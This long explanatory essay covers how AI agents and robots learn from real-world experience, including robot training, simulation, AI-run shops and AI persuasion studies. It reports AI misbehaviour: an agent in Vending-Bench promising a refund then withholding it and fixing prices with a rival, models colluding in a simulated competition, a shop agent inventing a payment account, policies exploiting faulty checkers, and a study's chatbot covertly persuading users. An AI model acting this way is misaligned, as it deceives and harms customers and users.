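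Other collections are larger. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has recorded 22 years of work by its parcel-sorting machines. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π*0.6* that the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 1,200 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour.

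| Data | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a leading model | 880 million | 100,000 |
| Videos on YouTube | 310 million | 35,000 |
| Waymo's driving, at 25 miles an hour | 11 million | 1,200 |
| Ambi's parcel sorting | 190,000 | 22 |
| Physical Intelligence's demonstrations | tens of thousands | roughly 2 to 10 |
| Largest remote-controlled set in Goldberg's estimate | 9,000 | 1 |

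The 100,000-year forecast assumes that data collection never speeds up, but it already has. Physical Intelligence published its figure three months after Goldberg's editorial. If companies collected one year of data this year and doubled the amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years after 17 years. A hundred thousand robots working day and night could collect that much in one year. Goldberg, who doesn't expect a 100,000-year wait either, uses the figure to argue for putting robots to work now, so that they collect data while they earn money.

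It is also unclear that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Physical Intelligence built its robot model on Gemma 3, which was already trained extensively on images and text, so it needed robot data only for what those leave out. A reader commenting on an essay by the roboticist Sergey Levine similarly argues that tennis players build most of their skill in drills and only then need strong opponents.

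On the other hand, counting hours of robot data overstates how much there is to learn from. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of remote-controlled recordings are useful. Ambi's 22 years of data mostly cover one task in similar buildings, while a general-purpose robot would need data from many tasks, objects and places. The gap in variety could therefore be wider than the gap in hours. I think Goldberg's figure is good evidence that robot data is scarce, but a poor guide to when the scarcity will end.

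YouTube's 35,000 years of video can't easily fill the gap, even though many of the videos show people cooking or folding laundry. Goldberg explains that it is extremely difficult to work out precise finger movements in three dimensions from flat video. Video also doesn't record how hard anyone is pressing.

### Learning from demonstrations

Training a robot usually starts with *teleoperation*, in which a person uses controls to steer the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt. A computer records the positions of the robot's joints and the images from its cameras. During training, a model predicts the next movements from the images and joint positions at one moment, and is adjusted so that its predictions come closer to what the person did. Researchers call this *imitation learning*.

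Each hour of recording takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy.

Physical Intelligence's system is a *vision-language-action model*, which produces movements from camera images and an instruction in words. It sends commands to the robot's joints 50 times a second. A robot with such a model has prior knowledge from text and pictures and from other robots' movements.

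Amin and colleagues point out that a model that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators. Its small errors also build up. If a sleeve slips a little, the robot may be in a position that no demonstration covers, and its next move is then likely to be worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, models trained only on demonstrations had an average success rate of 36.3% across five tasks.

The researchers then had people watch the robots and take over when something was going wrong. These corrections showed the model what to do in situations its own mistakes had caused, and training on them raised the average to 81.0%. But people had to keep watching the robots, so a larger fleet needed more people.

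General-purpose language models have also started to learn movement. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without training on those tasks. He attributes this to its pretraining, which included first-person videos and recordings of teleoperated robots. A robot can therefore start an unfamiliar task with some useful physical knowledge. *Robot-Use Agents* cautions that robots run by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that the models' thinking causes long delays between commands. A delay of a few seconds could make a robot drop a slipping glass, though it wouldn't matter when the robot is choosing which cupboard to open.

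### Practising on real robots

Robots have to practise to do better than their demonstrators. Physical Intelligence's method starts with a model trained on demonstrations and lets it attempt a task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes steps in to correct a mistake. The tasks take 5 to 15 minutes, so each success or failure label covers thousands of movements.

To assign credit, a second network learns a value estimate, in this case the number of steps left until success. Suppose it predicts 300 steps, and the robot then takes 50. If it now predicts 250, the robot is making normal progress. If it predicts 400, the robot has probably dropped something, and its recent actions get a score of 300 − 50 − 400, or −150. If it predicts 200, they get +50.

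The method then trains the robot's model on all the attempts, labelling each action good if its score passes a threshold and bad otherwise. Human corrections always count as good. When the robot works, it always receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This lets it learn from failed attempts without copying them.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which were folding varied laundry and making espresso. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. It also folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. This is encouraging performance in a new setting, but only the home and the clothes were new to the robot. It had already practised folding, and its model had learned from years' worth of demonstrations.

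#### Ninety-six robots learning together

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes an attempt to improve robots further without anyone demonstrating or correcting movements. The robots, two-armed AgiBot G2s, started with the models that had learned from corrections. They attempted a task on their own while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

The system imitates only the robots' successes and uses their failures to select which parts of those successes to emphasize in training. After a failure, it takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments and trains more often on what the robots did around them. If one robot jams a charger against the edge of its slot, the shared model trains more on how other robots inserted a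 charger from nearly the same position.

Each model then made 120 attempts on two robots that had not contributed to the training data:

| Task | Robots practising | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
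| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

People operating the robots remotely packed the phone correctly in only 75% of attempts, so the robots had become better at the task than people using the same arms. People using their own hands would presumably do much better.

More practice didn't always help. With 16 robots, the success rate for phone packing rose only from 79.2% to 86.7%, and with eight it fell. The researchers suspect that a small fleet's successes were too few and too similar to cover the ways the robots failed. The choice of training data also mattered a great deal. When 16 robots trained on randomly chosen successes, without the search for similar moments, the success rate fell to 64.2%. Training a robot to repeat what worked can therefore make it worse, even if every attempt is judged correctly.

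On the day with 96 robots, the fleet made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, or about 100 per robot. At the same pace, one robot would have needed 96 such days. Sharing experience among robots reduces the time learning takes, but not the number of attempts.

Improvement also slows as robots get better, because they fail less often. At a success rate of 79.2%, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides about 0.74 bits of information, but at 98.3% it provides only 0.12. The remaining failures still matter in a factory. A robot that takes two and a half minutes per box and fails on one in 60 spoils a box every two and a half hours.

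#### Practice without resetting the scene

A robot practising alone can't repeat a task such as putting a cube into a bowl until it has taken the cube out again. It could learn to restore the starting position, but picking up objects scattered by a failed attempt can be harder than the task itself. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoided most of this work by having the robot practise whatever task its last attempt had made possible.

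Their system, FIND, gave one robot arm eight tasks in four pairs, such as putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out, or opening and closing a drawer. Before each attempt, a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified which tasks were possible given the state of the table. The system then favoured those the robot had recently failed most often. If the robot had succeeded in 40% of its recent attempts at hanging up a mug and 90% of those at opening the drawer, the system was six times as likely to choose the mug task. After the attempt, the language model compared pictures from before and after to classify it as a success or failure. In a test on 100 pairs of pictures, its classifications all matched those made by people.

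The main robot model, trained on 50 demonstrations of each task, stayed fixed. A small network learned to adjust the robot's movements, and the robot used an adjustment only when another network predicted it would help.

Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to people who judged separate test attempts. In a typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and a person had to rescue it 30 times. In 21 of those cases, it had dropped something in an awkward position, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two they were out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

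FIND thus automated the judging of attempts and most of the resetting, which people had done for the 96 robots. But Fang and colleagues note that it depends on tasks that undo each other and on a model that can already attempt them. No second task can put spilled coffee back in the cup, for example. The robot also couldn't invent new tasks, so it got better at a known list without learning what an unfamiliar kitchen would require.

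### Practising in simulation

In a simulation, dropping an object does no damage and a reset takes an instant. A developer specifies each object's shape, weight and friction, and how the robot's joints move. At each small time step, the simulator calculates the forces on every object, moves the objects accordingly and renders what the robot's cameras would see. The agent uses these images to choose its next movement, and it can practise in thousands of copies of the simulation at once. When it does well enough, the developer transfers its policy to a real robot.

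This works well for drones and for robots that walk or do backflips, according to Goldberg, but it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Gripping depends on tiny changes in where surfaces touch, how they bend and the friction between them. Developers can't easily measure these changes, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Friction shows how a policy can succeed in simulation and fail in reality. A gripper that squeezes a glass from both sides holds it if

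2 × friction coefficient × squeezing force ≥ weight

A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. Suppose a robot practices in a simulator that uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, and learns to squeeze the glass with 4 newtons from each side. That grip can hold 4 newtons, so the glass stays put, and the robot may have learned not to squeeze harder because the glass could break. If the real glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.25, the same grip can hold only 2 newtons and the glass falls. The robot could not have learned this from its simulated practice, because every simulated glass was dry.

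Developers often vary friction, weight and lighting at random in training so that a robot's policy works across many conditions. This helps if the real values fall within the ranges used in training. It can also make the robot overcautious. For example, it may grip every glass firmly enough to hold the most slippery one, and crush the thinnest.

More practice in a learned world model can make a policy worse if the model is wrong. The review *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit the model's errors to get inflated predictions of success, much as language models learn to exploit a faulty checker. The review concludes that world models are useful for comparing options and predicting risks but can't replace measuring what physically happens.

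#### Transferring programs instead of movements

A policy may transfer more easily from simulation to a real robot if it consists of instructions to other software. In the *CaP-X* project, language models control a robot by writing programs that call tools for finding objects and moving the arm. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that training in simulation raised one model's success at stacking cubes from 4% to 44%, and that the model then reached 76% on a real arm with no further training. The two tests probably differed in other ways, so the higher figure doesn't mean that real cubes are easier to stack. The model had learned how to write a program for stacking cubes, and the same program can work on real cubes if the tools locate them correctly.

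In *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), several AI agents split a task into skills, such as finding an object, planning a grasp and steering the gripper around obstacles. They choose the skills from a library of more than 50 and connect them into a program. They run the program in simulation, use the contacts between objects to work out why it failed, and rewrite it until it stops improving. When objects were not in their usual positions, *GaP* succeeded 93% to 99% of the time, compared with about 20% for vision-language-action models.

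The difference probably arises because a program that measures where a cup is can use geometry to calculate a path to it anywhere, while a model that learned from demonstrations may have seen cups in only a few places. This supports Goldberg's view that companies should combine learning with conventional engineering until robots have collected much more data. The engineering provides knowledge that the robot would otherwise need thousands of attempts to learn.

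#### A simulation built from one video

In November 2026, the Berkeley team described a robot that had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a video of a real robot doing this and access to simulation software. In under an hour, the model built and refined a simulation that reproduced the video, including how the sponge changed shape. It then wrote a control program and improved it through repeated tests in the simulation. The real robot wiped the rod successfully with the final program, according to 张 (2026), *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

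In one test, however, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. The researchers gave the model a video of the failure, and the model identified the cause and corrected both the simulation and the program. So the system could learn from a single physical mistake, though people noticed it and supplied the video.

A more capable model might have made the same mistake. A solid rod 30 centimetres long and 2 centimetres thick weighs about 740 grams if it is steel and 250 grams if it is aluminium, and a hollow one weighs less. A video may not show which kind of rod it is. An agent that recognised its uncertainty could have touched the rod gently before wiping it, and the rod's movement would have given a better estimate of its weight. Reasoning can thus reduce the experience the agent needs to one careful push, provided the agent realises that the weight matters and that it doesn't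 know the weight. A fall would also be easy to correct, because the rod can be stood up again.

Some simulations take longer to build. MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* presents agents that furnish simulated rooms from a written description. One scene can take several hours, and the system doesn't yet include soft objects such as sponges. Vedder is still highly confident that the winning method for robots will be to build simulations from real scenes and train in them by trial and error. Goldberg calls physically accurate simulation of object handling a grand challenge. The rod example gives some support to both views, because the model built a useful simulation within an hour but got a basic physical property wrong.

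Ambi also uses the Berkeley method commercially, to analyse records of parcel sorting and update its robots. About 30% of its American fleet has the update, which lets each robot sort over 15,000 more parcels a year. That is a gain of roughly 0.3%, since Ambi's robots had sorted over 100 million parcels in 22 robot-years, or about 4.5 million per robot each year. Presumably, few large improvements remain for robots that have already sorted for years.

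### Self-driving cars

Robots have far more real experience of driving than of any task they do with their hands. Waymo's cars have driven for a total of 1,200 years, over 50 times as long as the 22 years Ambi's robots have spent sorting. In a study that TechSpot described, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

The size of the benefit in such comparisons depends heavily on which human drivers are the standard. Loupia reports Waymo's claim that its cars had avoided 841 injuries over their 271 million miles. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about 209 reported injuries over that distance, so Waymo must be comparing its cars with a much higher rate. That could be reasonable, since city streets probably have more injuries per mile than motorways and many minor injuries go unreported.

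A fleet's total record is also a poor guide to how well it will drive in its first weeks in a new city. Much of what a car has learned still applies there, such as how pedestrians move and how long it takes to brake. But driving in cities without trams or snow gives it no experience with either. If a fleet drives 99 miles in familiar cities for every mile in a new one, a crash rate ten times as high in the new city as in the familiar ones would raise its overall rate by only 9%.

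Goldberg explains that people log in remotely to guide Waymo's cars through some unfamiliar situations, much like the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theory. This works partly because a taxi can often stop and wait for advice. On a fast road it may have to react before advice comes, so it still needs some skills before it drives there. Goldberg also says that Waymo and Ambi combine learned models with conventional engineering, whose components engineers can test and repair one at a time.

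### Designing proteins

Some laboratory experiments suit a newcomer better than driving does, because the agent can make many attempts at once and failures do little harm. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models had designed new proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates. OpenAI says about 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests.

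An 11% success rate is enough here, though it would be disastrous for a surgeon or a driver. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one binds is about 90% in a batch of 20 and 99% in a batch of 40. Each test also gives about half a bit of information, far more than another success from a robot that hardly ever fails.

The model can design proteins much faster than a laboratory can make and test them, so testing limits how quickly any further rounds can go. Binding is also only an early sign of whether a protein is useful. If the aim is a medicine, researchers still have to find out whether it is safe and works in patients, which can take years.

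## Learning to act among people and in markets

How customers respond to a shopkeeper depends partly on what she has done before, because they remember last month's prices and form opinions of her, most of which they keep to themselves. Whether a protein binds its target, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many designs the laboratory tested before it.

Suppose a shopkeeper normally sells 100 bags of coffee a week at £4 each. For one week she cuts the price to £3 and sells 160, so her takings rise from £400 to £480. But 40 of the extra 60 bags went to regulars who were stocking up, and the next week she sells only 60 bags at the old price, for £240. Over the two weeks she takes £720 instead of £800. A second sale wouldn't repeat the experiment, because some regulars now expect sales and put off buying until the next one.

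Physical systems can be complicated, and a bent bracket stays bent, but an engineer can usually test another of the same kind, and the load at which it bends doesn't depend on the engineer's plans. Customers' behaviour does depend on what they believe about the shopkeeper and what they hope to get from her. If she gives a discount to everyone who complains, people will start to complain when nothing is wrong, so acting on complaints makes them less reliable as feedback. Rivals respond too, and such reactions can build on one another, as the players' orders did in the beer game.

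If the shop were modeled as a Markov decision process, its state would have to include what every customer remembers and expects, and the shopkeeper can observe very little of that. Regulars who stop coming seldom explain why, and those who do explain may give a polite reason instead of the true one.

People, unlike objects, can answer a newcomer's questions, say what they want and point out mistakes before they do much harm. An agent that does badly among people may therefore have lacked feedback or failed to use the feedback it had.

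### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web and email Andon Labs staff to ask them to restock the shelves. The full record of the business was too long for the model's context, so the agent had to rely on notes.

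The shop lost money. The steepest fall came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Most of its mistakes had little to do with missing feedback:

| Mistake | What the agent knew or could have checked | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online | The customer had named the price | Failure to act on an offer |
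| Quoted prices for metal cubes that were below cost | The cost | No research before replying |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Which account it really used | Invented detail |
| Sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where it was free | A customer pointed this out | Ignored feedback |
| Gave staff 25% off when about 99% of customers were staff | An employee pointed this out | Agreeableness and poor memory |
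| Raised a price because of high demand only once | What had sold, but not what people would pay | Too little exploration |

Only the last mistake seems to come from a newcomer's lack of feedback. To find out what people would pay, the agent had to try higher prices, and it did so once, when it raised the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. In the other cases, it could get the information with little or no effort, and twice customers told it directly.

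After the employee questioned the staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An item that costs $2 and sells for $2.50 earns 50 cents. At 25% off, it sells for about $1.88 and loses 12 cents. Anyone can work this out without experience of the market.

Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, and also lists learning and memory among the model's main difficulties. These faults probably made each other worse. An agent that forgets why it ended the discounts must decide again each time someone asks for one, and its training makes it inclined to agree.

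### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report with the same main title, describes how the business did with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Some of the changes directly addressed the earlier mistakes. The stock system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, and a customer database kept track of orders. The agent could also collect payment before ordering. When someone asked for a new product, its instructions required it to check the price and delivery time before answering. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but they were more realistic. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most useful changes and compares them to an institution's memory.

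Nobody trained the models specifically to run a shop. People at Anthropic and Andon Labs had studied the first phase and put its lessons into the instructions and tools. Much of the improvement therefore came from what people had learned from the first phase's feedback.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor had many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses, much as AI judges tend to make the same errors.

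Discounts fell partly because the customers, who were employees, had begun to tire of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a certain choice. The agent ended up announcing that a human employee was now chief executive. Because the models, tools, instructions and customers all changed in the same months, it is impossible to tell from sales figures alone how much each change contributed.

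In another case, an employee proposed immediately fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Trial and error is a poor way to learn this rule, since an illegal contract can still make money.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later tested the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Unlike most customers, they were looking for faults. By June 2026, a co-founder of Andon Labs said that the office machine did about as well as people could, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs has an interest in saying so, but the claim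 is plausible after a year of corrections.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also built a simulated version of the business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

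TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is 18% of the estimate for a good strategy, though competition may have lowered what they could earn. Stronger models have come out since.

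Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one in *Project Vend*, had instructions that stressed profit, and it pursued profit too aggressively. It promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In a competitive version, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. AI shopkeepers therefore don't inevitably give things away, as the one in *Project Vend* did.

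Withholding the refund might have been the right policy in the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists the day, season, weather and price as influences on sales, but not how the agent has treated its customers. In a real office, if a regular customer brings in $1 of profit a week, withholding a $2 refund could drive them away and cost $52 over the next year, and more if they tell colleagues. If a simulator leaves this out, its feedback on refunds is biased, and further practice would strengthen the bad habit.

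### Shops run by AI in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. By September the balance was down to $60,000. Slashdot quotes one reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, and another who met a clerk an hour into his shift, when two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

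An agent named Mona, which Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm, had similar trouble. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000, according to AP (2026). In November it was still making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

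Some of the mistakes resemble those in *Project Vend*. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. A co-founder thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. A record of when someone arrived is very clear feedback, so the likely causes were poor memory and leniency.

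Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A person new to the café would have noticed the missing stove on the first day. Mona couldn't see the kitchen as that person would, but it could have asked the baristas before ordering.

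Luna's staff sometimes changed the feedback without meaning to. The clerk told a reporter that he occasionally ignored a request to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. An agent that doesn't know its request was ignored may judge the request by results that had nothing to do with it.

Choosing what to sell is harder to learn, because the agent has to find out what people in one neighbourhood want. Luna stocked books, games, soap dispensers and, according to Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), too many candles. A business with few customers also gives the agent little feedback. With 100 customers a day, the shopkeeper needed a month to compare her two greetings. If only 20 people a day enter the café, Mona would need more than five months to compare two menus with an equally small difference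 in results.

People who walk past the shop give it no feedback, though they are the ones it most needs to attract. Those who do come in aren't typical, since many want to see a shop run by AI. After 13 days in business, Luna noted in *On Running a Real Business* that novelty brings people in once. Early sales therefore overstate later demand, which makes the opening weeks what Hogarth and colleagues call a wicked environment.

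Nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager. A capable person running the same shop might also have lost money, so the losses don't show how much worse the agents did than a human newcomer would have.

### Out-arguing debate champions

Persuasion also depends on how people respond, yet AI did well at it from the start. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's agreement on average, compared with a non-political chat.

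| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had picked the topics themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

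In the first round, none of the persuaders learned how well they had done. The coached debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their average result rose by only one point, which could be chance. Each had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, and one person's change of mind is a noisy measure of how good an argument was.

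In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers' experience may have helped them less in a typed chat than it would in person.

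The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. More claims were associated with more persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

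Even at human speed, the AI matched coached champions without having practised on these participants. Pretraining had given it a large stock of facts and arguments. The researchers also told it to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments, so it benefited from feedback that other people had collected. Experience recorded in text can replace a good deal of practice here.

Quick replies from the other person seem to matter less. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found that neither tailoring the message to the individual nor holding a conversation worked much better than one generic message. If the same arguments persuade most people, an agent can do well while learning almost nothing about the person it is persuading. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that language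 models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants had another chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the human persuaders showed a lasting effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

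In all these experiments, researchers had paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

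The single conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations.

The researchers had expected nearly every user to come across the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page, but 40% of users still never saw the subject mentioned. The researchers were experts who had tested their instructions on real conversations beforehand, yet they needed several weeks of results to discover how seldom the subject would come up.

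This scarcity explains only part of the difference. If the covert argument had no effect on people who never saw it, its average effect on the rest was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A remark in passing presumably persuades less than a whole discussion. Its effect also had days or weeks to fade, while the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

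The chatbot could have raised the subject more often, but people would then have been more likely to notice and might have used it less. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies measure changes of opinion among people who have to take part, and ignore whether those people find AI campaigning legitimate. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to keep people listening as well as change their minds.

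### Why some social tasks are easier to start

Both the persuaders and the shop agents could draw on a huge amount of text. It contained most of what the persuaders needed, since arguments about public policy are already in writing and work on many different people. But books on retailing don't cover what will sell on Luna's street in San Francisco or whether Mona's café has a stove. Mona could quickly find out about the stove by asking the baristas, but Luna can't learn what will sell until people come in and buy things.

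An agent's success also depends on whether people gain by misleading it. Someone discussing a policy with an AI for 14 minutes has little to gain by doing so, and the conversation ends before they learn how to exploit it. A shop's customers can keep trying for months, and they profit when they succeed. If an agent has a 99% chance of refusing each request for free goods, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 requests works. A customer who finds a trick that works can reuse it and tell others. An AI trying to persuade people can fail with most of them and still have a large average effect, because one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

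Long tasks also require more memory. A 14-minute conversation fits easily into a model's context, but Luna had to apply a policy it had written months before. Better records and compulsory checks helped a great deal in *Project Vend*, so this weakness comes partly from the tools an agent is given and may shrink quickly. But better memory won't bring more customers into the café or reveal why people walk past. A capable agent should therefore start well at writing a fundraising appeal or explaining a policy, and less well at choosing a new shop's stock or deciding which strangers to trust with credit.

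## Whether a highly capable agent would be competent on arrival

A capable agent may write a good fundraising appeal at the first attempt and still stock a shop badly. Would this also be true of an AI far more capable than today's? Suppose a system came to surpass everyone at reasoning and planning while it was confined to a data centre. The case for expecting it to start badly in shops, hospitals and factories rests on four premises:

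1. Acting well in a setting takes facts about it that a newcomer doesn't have.
2. Reasoning and simulation can't supply these facts.
3. Gathering them takes a long time in the world.
4. No better way of learning removes the need to gather them.

If all four premises hold, the agent can either act without the facts and make mistakes, or wait and ask, which is slow. But the premises must all hold for the same facts. Mona couldn't have deduced that the Stockholm café had no stove, but it could have asked, so the argument doesn't account for the 120 eggs. It does apply to how many regulars a shop will lose over a £1 price rise, which can take months to learn. So how badly a capable newcomer starts depends on how many important facts are slow to learn in this way.

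### The missing record of how people work

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed defends most of this argument. He disputes the expectation that once AI systems can do AI research, they will soon surpass people at everything without leaving the data centre. He argues that for most tasks, people have left descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing them. The internet has many articles on how to raise money for a company, for example, but hardly any full records of the meetings in which someone did it. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

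Software is the main exception, because the code that programmers put online is the work itself. Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour (ten billion hours is about 5 million working years). He thinks most other tasks today are in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

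The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that people in organisations know much that nobody has written down. They warn against treating exam results as evidence of professional skill. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law. Preparing a legal filing also involves judgement calls that competent lawyers can disagree on.

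General knowledge can make up for a missing record in some settings. Nobody had published solutions to the private games in ARC-AGI-3, yet the best models now win them in fewer moves than a typical person. The AI that matched coached debating champions had never practised on the people it was persuading. These results count against Reed's claim that practice is indispensable for most tasks, at least if the practice has to come before the agent starts the task. In the games, the models got all the practice they needed during play, because each move had an immediate and harmless result.

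The gap is still clear elsewhere. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in math but can't do his video editor's job. That fits Reed's account, since the web is full of finished videos but has few records of an editor's choices or a client's reasons for rejecting a draft. However, a human editor also starts a new job without those records, and learns the client's taste from a few rounds of comments. The missing records therefore explain why an agent lacks the skill on its first day, but not why it would still lack it after a month. Patel attributes the failure to the models' limited ability to learn.

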